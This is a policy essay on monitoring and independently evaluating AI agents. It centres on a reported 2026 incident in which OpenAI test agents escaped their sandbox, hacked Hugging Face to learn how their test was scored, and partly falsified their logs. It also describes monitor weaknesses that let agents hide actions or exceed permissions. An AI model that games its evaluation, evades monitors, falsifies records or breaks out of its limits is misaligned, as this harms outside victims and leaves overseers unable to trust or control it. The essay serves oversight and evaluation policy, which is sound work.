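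Companies that host open-weight models could provide some protection. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, points out that an open-weight model may be unusable for people who lack the computing power or a suitable interface. Many of them would rent access from a company that could run its own filters and close accounts. These measures wouldn't stop a criminal with enough hardware to run the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and a promise to monitor them afterwards is a poor substitute for it.

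### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use and that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models ran "under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

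OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a closed environment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents trained to be persistent began looking for other ways to get a good score, and found that they could leave messages for one another on a server meant for software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

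Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter the company's systems and copy four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could fool it. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

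*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed several warnings. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report. Agents reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed an agent doing so. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's systems raised another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, and the company connected the two events on 20 July.

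The victim was the first outsider to discover the attack. A monitor at OpenAI's public interface could not have seen any of this, because the agents were not working for a customer. A government test before release might not have caught it either, since OpenAI had no plans to release the research model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned 18 months earlier that internal use of powerful models could endanger the public.

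The safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers might have helped if it had also used them internally. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it examined. In another experiment, the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. Both results are preliminary, and OpenAI again had the benefit of hindsight.

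OpenAI also says that its filters against hacking would have flagged the activity. This is less impressive, because they would probably also have flagged the permitted parts of a hacking test. A reviewer that checks whether an action goes beyond the assigned task is more useful here than a filter that detects hacking. An outside company could run such a reviewer inside a developer's test environment, but only if the developer gave it access.

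OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June, OpenAI would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack.

### Filters and highly capable agents

Some sceptics think that filters added after training are the wrong tool for highly capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a version of this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If people forbid the plan an agent prefers, it may choose the most similar plan they forgot to forbid. More capable agents can think of more plans, so a list of forbidden actions becomes less reliable as agents become more dangerous.

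The Hugging Face attack fits this argument. On 6 July, OpenAI put a rebuilt package server online with the known routes blocked, and agents found another way to the internet in less than two days. The agents had previously left their messages in files, but now put them in folder names.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found successful fakes, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. But if agents became better at this, a monitor would need records that the agent can't alter, such as network traffic logged on a separate machine.

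Anthropic's results measure how well a filter resists people trying to get information out of Claude, so they don't resolve the sceptics' doubts. An agent that tries to get around a filter on its own initiative poses a different problem and may have thousands of attempts.

Still, a barrier that an agent will eventually get past can be useful if it gives people time to intervene. OpenAI had that time but didn't use it. Removing the tendency in training is also difficult, because training had rewarded these agents for cheating. The developer can also withdraw a model altogether, which no outside filter can do. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

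## Outside evaluators who test the monitors, and their independence

OpenAI's security tools raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people on call let the test continue. A monitor can work as designed and still prevent nothing if nobody acts on its alerts. It can also miss a whole category of activity for months without its operator noticing, because activity it never reads produces no alerts.

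An outside evaluator can look for both problems. Testing and monitoring complement each other particularly well here, because an evaluation that may last only a few weeks improves a monitor that runs every day.

### Coverage, detection and response

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, recommends checking whether a company's monitors cover agent activity that could have serious consequences, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether the right people review the alarms.

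Harm can get through at any of these stages, so the success rates multiply. Suppose an evaluator sets up 100 harmful sessions with Tiller on its developer's internal network. The monitor reads 90 of them and flags 80% of those, and a person acts in time on half of the alarms. The developer then stops 36 of the 100 sessions, although a test of detection alone would give a score of 80%.

The same arithmetic helps the developer decide what to fix. If it raised detection from 80% to 95%, it would stop about 43 sessions. If it kept detection at 80% but got its staff to act in time on 90% of alarms, it would stop about 65.

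With only 100 staged sessions, the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower than 36%. The staged failures may also differ from real ones. An evaluator can reduce this problem by red-teaming the monitor, which means acting as an agent that knows about the monitor and tries to evade it. Red-teaming is good at finding ways to evade the monitor, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent would find them.

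Response is the hardest stage to test fairly, because staff who expect a test will probably watch the alarms more closely. Unannounced assessments, which Charnock and colleagues list as an option, would give a better idea of how staff respond on an ordinary Sunday night.

### Turning a safeguard test into an estimate of risk

A developer can't judge from a list of weaknesses alone whether its product is safe enough to release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to reach that judgement from such a list by building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its example, which AISI developed with Redwood Research, the research programme MATS and MIT, concerns a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant that criminals might misuse.

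The developer first has red-teamers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the red-teamers can test them separately and combine the results. The developer then puts the combined estimate into an "uplift model", along with the results of capability tests and an analysis of who might attack and how. The model estimates how much the safeguards discourage real misuse and how much risk remains. If the developer has set a limit in advance, it can compare the remaining risk with that limit.

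In a simplified example with made-up numbers, 1,000 people a year want to use Tiller to break into companies. 2% of them would succeed working alone, and 10% would succeed with Tiller's full help. Red-teamers find that it takes about 30 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that 50 of the 1,000 would persist that long. The rest would go back to working alone.

| Situation | People who get Tiller's help | Successful break-ins | Extra break-ins because of Tiller |
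|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller doesn't exist | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Safeguards take 30 hours to get past | 50 | 24 | 4 |
| Someone publishes a three-hour method | 400 | 52 | 32 |

If the developer had set a limit of 10 extra break-ins a year, it could release Tiller but would have to act once the three-hour method appeared. AISI therefore wants the developer to keep measuring the risk after release, for example by repeating the tests or paying people who report jailbreaks. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer can improve its safeguards or change how it offers the product.

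The least reliable number is the estimate that 50 people would persist for 30 hours. Red-teamers can time their own attempts, but they have no such data on when criminals would give up. If 200 people persisted that long, Tiller would cause 16 extra break-ins, and the developer should not have released it. The method is still useful because it lets other people see the guess and dispute it.

It suits misuse by people better than misbehaviour by agents, which don't give up after 30 hours. To find out whether an agent could get past its monitor, evaluators need to examine the monitor from inside the company.

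### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses for its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. One weakness could cause Anthropic's software to miscategorize some of the agents' activity, which made a monitor much less likely to read it.

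The fault was in coverage, so better detection would not have fixed this. Coverage can vary greatly by category. Anthropic's monitors read every output in one category of internal traffic and 0.02% of outputs in another.

METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot the flaw, which is good evidence for sending evaluators inside the company. A remote evaluator could have tested the monitor on thousands of transcripts without learning that some transcripts might never reach it.

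But one person with three weeks and access to part of a system can only prove that some holes exist. The exercise couldn't show how many others remained or how likely Anthropic's agents were to use them.

### Two assessments at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate what its agents had done. They had only two days on site at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Being there helped them ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading and request a fuller set of transcripts. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly.

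The three researchers also had too little time to read all 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, which would have meant reading about eight a minute during their days on site. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

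Their findings about what the agents did are still the best outside account of the attack, but relying on AI to read the records risks correlated failure. If the agents that read the records shared a blind spot with the agents that wrote the messages, three people could not have checked enough of the records to notice.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring was separate. It ran from 21 July, the day after OpenAI worked out that its agents were behind the attack, to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

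They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI's figure of 99.9% coverage would be much less reassuring if an agent could put its worst actions in the remaining 0.1%. The researchers also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. An agent that exploited both weaknesses would have had more power and less supervision.

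OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work finished. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they expected more openness in future evaluations.

Some delay is sensible. If the evaluators had described a vulnerability before OpenAI fixed it, attackers could have used the description, and perhaps a model that found it online could have too. But outsiders can't tell how much of the ten weeks OpenAI spent on fixes.

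OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified this. Checking the fixes would probably take much less time than the original review, because the researchers already know what to try. The review also applies only to the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding that system during the review, and by October it had changed the system described in the summary.

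### What GovAI recommends

Charnock and colleagues identify seven things that a developer and an evaluator have to settle before an embedded assessment:

- what the evaluator may examine
- how it gathers information
- how long it stays
- when it comes
- which terms govern access, security, independence and legal protection
- what it publishes
- whom it tells about a serious problem

Each has weaker and stronger options. For example, the public might learn nothing about an assessment, learn only that it took place, or receive a summary or a detailed report. An evaluator with a serious concern might have no formal way to raise it, or be able to take it to a senior employee, the board or a government.

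The authors recommend that the assessment cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason each time it refused access. The assessment would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and state whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

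They also want the developer to publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts, and to report on its progress. If OpenAI had done this after the summer review, outsiders would at least have known which fixes it claimed to have made.

Developers may limit evaluators' access because they worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator working on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Their remedies include escorts, company devices and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival. Some senior US bank examiners face a similar rule and must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. An evaluator bound by strict rules like these might pose less risk than an employee who can join a competitor without waiting.

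Developers also take a legal risk when they invite evaluators in, because doing so creates records that could be used against them. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, this risk could discourage companies from taking part, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

The paper mentions that an exit clause could allow a developer to withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such a clause would do more harm than good. If a developer went through ten assessments and withdrew from the three with the worst findings, the public would see seven fairly good reports and not know that the others were missing.

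OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they consist of four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is compatible with GovAI's recommendations if it has a limit.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

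OpenAI's four agreements give the assessors different jobs. Apollo's six researchers will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. About six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had proposed almost the same four claims, so Apollo influenced what it would examine.

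METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. According to OpenAI's terms, as thezvi quotes them, METR will look for bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can question saved versions of the model, read records of its training and see what the monitors flagged. Within these limits METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two sides have reached a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled what it will cover.

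Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It has access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw working notes. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

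| | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agent monitoring, security controls and permissions, alignment | Mostly alignment; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Access | Equal to that of employees doing similar work | Apollo: agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce: selected models and tests |
| Duration | Continuous | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with a longer visit planned for 2027 |
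| Redaction | Narrow, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo: the same exclusion, but OpenAI can withhold the supporting evidence |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every three months | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: one report, with no results on internal-only models |

The most obvious gap is in the security controls and permissions of internal agents. None of the four assessors focuses mainly on these, although the summer review found a possible way for Codex to escape its limits.

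The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter even more. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous tendency in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not warn Hugging Face or other potential targets.

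Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If an engineer at Tiller's developer mentioned over lunch that the monitor had been off for two weekends, an assessor under the same rule could publish this only if the company confirmed it or the logs showed it. The rule makes some sense, because people misremember things. But an assessor who is allowed to see only certain logs might be unable to establish a fact that everyone in the conversation knew.

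The November terms clearly improve on the summer terms in one respect, because they let readers know where the gaps are. Under the summer terms, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions to their summary. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions and say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce will report which access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

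### Employee-level access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce likewise says its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would therefore have good reason to avoid them.

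OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is only partly right about standards, because the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard, had already set out minimum conditions for embedded assessments, and GovAI had published its recommendations two months earlier. Neither is binding, but OpenAI could have adopted them.

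The angriest critics are three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. thezvi reports that all three were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. They say the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access after Altman's promise. The three may not be neutral after losing their jobs, but they know better than most what an outsider would need to see.

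Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. A company could use this power to keep out the most persistent investigators. But Charnock and colleagues point out that states also have to consent to individual nuclear inspectors, so approval of staff does not by itself make an inspection worthless. Allowing the assessors to report each rejection would help.

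thezvi's own objection is more serious. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. After an attack in which staff received warnings and let the test go on, this is a strange thing to leave out. Even so, he calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI agreed to anything, since nobody had forced it to.

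The limits will affect some conclusions more than others. One of Apollo's four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single case in the logs would disprove it, and Apollo might well find one in the models and periods it can examine. But if it finds none, it can't rule out an attempt by another model or in another period. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at Nightingale, who said the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

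Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo still accepted OpenAI's terms. This was probably the right decision for a first attempt, as long as readers treat a clean report as covering only what Apollo was allowed to examine.

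### Evaluators with something to sell

Evaluators also have their own interests. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments either. Apollo Research disagrees with this approach and generally asks for a fair market price, because it thinks a healthy evaluation industry needs to pay its evaluators (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025).

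An unpaid evaluator doesn't lose income if it upsets the developer, but it needs donors and may struggle to hire enough people. A paid evaluator can grow, but may hesitate to report a finding that could lose it the next contract. Both need the developer to grant them access again.

Apollo's published rules deal with some of these problems. Apollo refuses work if its pay depends on the result. It accepts no separate grants or investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps employees with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of that company. But Apollo published these rules about three months before it introduced Watcher, and they don't mention product sales.

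Selling Watcher could bias Apollo's evaluations in either direction. Apollo would have a reason to go easy on a developer that bought Watcher, and it might gain from finding a developer's own monitor inadequate. Watcher also works with Claude Code and Codex, so Apollo depends on Anthropic and OpenAI to let its software see what their agents are about to do. None of this shows that Apollo has ever altered a finding, and its agreement to explain its limits publicly makes that somewhat less likely.

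There is a good case for letting evaluators build monitors, though they can do this without selling one to the company they are evaluating. Someone who has built a monitor knows how an action can escape detection, how many false alarms programmers will tolerate before they turn the monitor off, and how hard it is to decide whether opening a password file should score a 5 or a 6. An evaluator who has only read about monitors would probably ask worse questions.

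Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward because, if it suggests a change to a model's training and later assesses the result, it will be assessing its own advice. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is closer to internal safety work than to an independent check, though it may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers.

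Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, a large consulting firm that is both one of its embedded evaluators and its commercial partner. If a firm earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, an alarming report about Claude could cost it sales, even without pressure from Anthropic.

### The rule for financial auditors

Financial auditors had this problem long before AI evaluators did. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed the following year, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

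Section 201 of the Act bars a firm from selling certain other services to a public company while auditing it. The firm may still sell those services to companies it doesn't audit. It may also sell an audit client services the section doesn't bar, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

Several of the barred services have close equivalents in AI:

| Barred for a financial auditor | Closest equivalent for an AI evaluator | Why the reason carries over |
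|---|---|---|
| Designing the client's financial information systems | Building the developer's monitor | The evaluator would be testing its own product |
| Taking over the client's internal audit | Reviewing the monitor's alarms every day | The evaluator would be judging its own response |
| Performing management functions | Deciding how to change a model's training | The evaluator would be testing the results of its own decision |

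An embedded evaluator could end up reviewing alarms every day without anyone intending it, perhaps because the developer's team is short-staffed. The developer would then need someone else to give an independent opinion on the response to those alarms.

Advance approval would also carry over well. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already receives Transluce's full findings. It could also approve or refuse any other business between OpenAI and its assessors, and publish a list of what it approves. OpenAI's announcement of the November agreements includes a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company has accepted part of this idea.

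Section 201 covers services that an auditor sells to its client, so it would not settle the Accenture case, where a partnership lets both sides earn money from other people. US securities regulators have a separate rule that restricts business relationships between auditors and the companies they audit. AI evaluators would also need an equivalent of that rule.

The biggest difference is that public companies must have an auditor, though they can change auditors. A public board also inspects the auditors' work. An AI developer that dislikes its evaluators can usually stop inviting them. A ban on side business would do little about this, because evaluators would still need the developer to give them access. A legal duty to be evaluated would help more. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they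 comply with the law. A developer under such a law could still choose a lenient auditor.

Few organisations have the skill to do this work, so a rule barring evaluators from selling monitors to anyone would push some of them out of evaluation or stop them from building useful tools. The narrower rule for financial auditors makes more sense. Under that rule, Apollo could not evaluate a developer that used Watcher as its own monitor, but it could sell Watcher to the insurer and still evaluate OpenAI.

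The case of Tiller's developer is less clear. The rule for auditors would allow Apollo to evaluate the developer and also sell Watcher to the insurer, because the insurer would be a different client. But a report that made Tiller look dangerous might persuade more of Tiller's customers to buy Watcher. Apollo should disclose such sales in its report, and the insurer should ask someone other than Apollo to evaluate Watcher.

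## Who may see the data, who may intervene and who is responsible

An outside evaluator can establish that a monitor works, but contracts and laws determine what the vendor may do about an alarm. Those contracts and laws are hardest to apply when one model fails at several companies at once.

Suppose Tiller's developer releases version 3.3 on a Friday afternoon. About 2,000 companies use Tiller, and 200 of them buy monitoring from an independent vendor. At 6:10 that evening, the vendor's monitor detects Tiller taking an administrator's password from an old file at the insurer, entering a backup server and starting to copy customer records to a public file-sharing site. It detects the same steps at a hospital at 6:40 and at a bank at 7:15. The three customers have signed different contracts.

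| Customer | What the vendor may keep | What the monitor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Full records for 30 days | Block an action |
| Hospital | Only the time, type and severity of an alarm | Block an action |
| Bank | Full records, for the bank's own protection only | Send an alert |

The monitor therefore blocks the copying at the insurer and the hospital. At the bank it can only send an alert to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday, and the records of 300,000 people end up on the public site.

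### What the vendor may read

A single alarm of this kind could have a local cause, such as a careless instruction. Suppose each customer has a one-in-1,000 chance of such an alarm on any evening. Among 200 customers, at least one alarm would then occur on about 18% of evenings, but three or more on only about one evening in 900. The vendor has much better evidence than any of its customers that something is wrong with Tiller itself. (It should also check its own work. If it changed the monitor's rules that afternoon, three false alarms would be no great surprise.)

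But the vendor may not have the right to combine the three alarms. Its contract with the bank lets it use the bank's records only to protect the bank. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also generally requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to follow the customer's instructions. The vendor has little left to compare from the hospital, because it deleted the details as soon as the monitor had made its decision.

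Customers have good reasons for such terms. The hospital's logs contain patients' details, and a vendor that stored the logs of 200 companies would be an attractive target for thieves. The bank's logs might show a competitor how its software works and where it is weak. Removing names doesn't fully solve these problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

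Deleting everything also makes incidents harder to investigate, because investigators need to know what the user asked for, what the agent did and whether anyone had changed its permissions. If Tiller's developer has also promised the hospital not to keep its data, the hospital's own logs may be the only record. A reasonable compromise would be for the monitor to save a sealed copy of the records of any serious event on a server that the hospital controls and Tiller can't reach. The vendor would keep nothing more than it does now, and the hospital would decide who could open the copy.

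### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic built Clio, a system it described in December 2024, to learn what people use Claude for without having its staff read their conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation in a sample, leaving out names and other private details. Another program groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude then writes a title and a description for each group.

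Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, because a description of a small group could identify someone. Claude also checks the descriptions for remaining private details. Analysts can then browse the remaining groups, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

In Anthropic's own test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. It also helped the company find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation would have revealed the network.

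On Friday evening, though, if the vendor used a similar system that required at least ten customers in a group, this privacy rule would hide the problem because the system would discard the group of three. If the vendor lowered the minimum to three, a description that mentioned patient records could identify the hospital, especially if it were the vendor's only hospital customer. The summaries might also leave out the exact commands that the developer needs to reproduce the fault. And because a system like Clio processes past conversations in batches, it is better at finding patterns afterwards than at stopping a problem as it happens.

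For a known type of failure, the vendor could do better with a short record that contains no customer text: the model version, the type of action, its severity, the hour, and whether the action succeeded. Three matching records would be enough to justify a phone call. A vendor with enough customers would benefit from both these records and Clio, because the records can reveal only failures that already have a category, while Clio can group events that nobody had thought to look for.

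### Whom the vendor may tell, and whom it must

The vendor should tell the bank about the breach. If the GDPR applies, the vendor probably must do so without undue delay, and the bank has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the authority counted from the alert at 7:15 p.m. on Friday, a bank employee who opened the inbox at 9 a.m. on Monday would have about ten hours left.

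Telling Tiller's developer would do more good. The vendor monitors a tenth of Tiller's customers, so if they are typical, three cases among them suggest about 30 in total. The developer could look for the others and fix the model. But the bank's contract may forbid the vendor from sharing anything it learned from the bank's data. The short record would also help here, if the contract allowed the vendor to share it. The vendor could also advise its other 197 customers to cut off version 3.3's internet access, without naming the three.

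California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, but these would help little on Friday, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows. The engrossed text, which predates the signed act, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

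Friday's events probably don't qualify. Nobody has died or been hurt, and financial damage counts only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can qualify before it does any harm, if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But this part of the definition refers to the developer's own controls and monitoring, so if Tiller had deceived the vendor's monitor, the developer could argue it had nothing to report.

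According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 uses the same four kinds of incident and normally requires reports within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules. The comparison found that neither requires near misses to be reported or has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually. The blocked actions at the insurer and the hospital were near misses, and the bank's loss is too small to be reportable under SB 53. Even if each of the three had suffered $400 million of damage, it would be unclear whether the law should treat this as one incident of $1.2 billion or three smaller ones. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

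The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in one respect, because it includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The exposure of 300,000 people's bank records might well qualify. But the duty to report it would again fall on the company that provides the AI, not on the company that noticed the failure.

The vendor can still report voluntarily. Illinois will have a reporting channel for both developers and the public, though officials must review only the developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. Such channels are worth having because automated monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. For example, one of the bank's customers might find her own records online before the bank reads its alert.

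### Who can stop Tiller

The powers to report, block one action, suspend a customer's system and withdraw a model differ most in what a mistake would cost. Suppose a leak costs a customer $5 million, wrongly blocking one action wastes $20 of a programmer's time, and suspending Tiller for a weekend costs a customer $50,000 in delayed work. Withdrawing the model from all 2,000 customers for the weekend would then cost $100 million. If the fault is real, the developer expects another 40 leaks before Monday, which would cost $200 million.

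An intervention is worthwhile if the harm from intervening by mistake is less than the damage the intervention would prevent multiplied by the chance that the fault is real. For a suspension, this calculation assumes that Tiller has already tried to leak records at that customer and would succeed if it tried again.

| Power | Who holds it | Cost if the alarm is false | How likely the fault must be |
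|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Vendor | A few hours of work | Very slightly |
| Block one action | Vendor, if the customer allows it | $20 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Suspend Tiller at one customer | Customer | $50,000 | 1% |
| Withdraw Tiller everywhere | Developer | $100 million | 50% |

The vendor can therefore block an action on weak evidence, but nobody should withdraw the whole model on the same evidence. The developer can instead return every customer to version 3.2, which is cheaper than withdrawing the model. This might cost $1,000 per customer, or $2 million in total, and would be worthwhile if there were even a 1% chance that the update had caused the leaks. Developers should therefore keep the previous version ready, although going back to it won't help if it has the same fault.

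The customer should normally decide whether to suspend its own system. If Tiller were repairing the hospital's admissions software, shutting Tiller down could delay treatment, and the vendor wouldn't know that. But the hospital has to give somebody this authority before the weekend. It could also agree that the vendor may suspend Tiller after two serious alarms if nobody answers the phone for 15 minutes.

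Developers need a similar arrangement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Some companies may have had clearer rules than they published, but a vendor with an urgent warning outside working hours needs to know whom to call.

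A vendor that can stop other companies' systems also needs to be accountable to someone. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, by sending out a faulty update to software that had extensive control over those machines. An attacker who broke into a monitoring vendor might be able to do something similar on purpose. A vendor could also abuse its power. For example, if it sold its own coding agent, it would gain from making Tiller look unreliable.

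Customers can reduce these risks by requiring the vendor to record a reason for every block and keeping the power to overrule any block at any hour. An outsider should also review a random sample of blocks, including uncontested ones, since a programmer in a hurry may work around a wrong decision instead of complaining. None of this should delay an emergency block, because the review can happen afterwards.

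### Laws in force and laws still to come

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate these models and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues note that the code requires them to give the office their safety policies. The code also requires independent outside evaluations, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the developer searches properly and finds no suitable evaluator.

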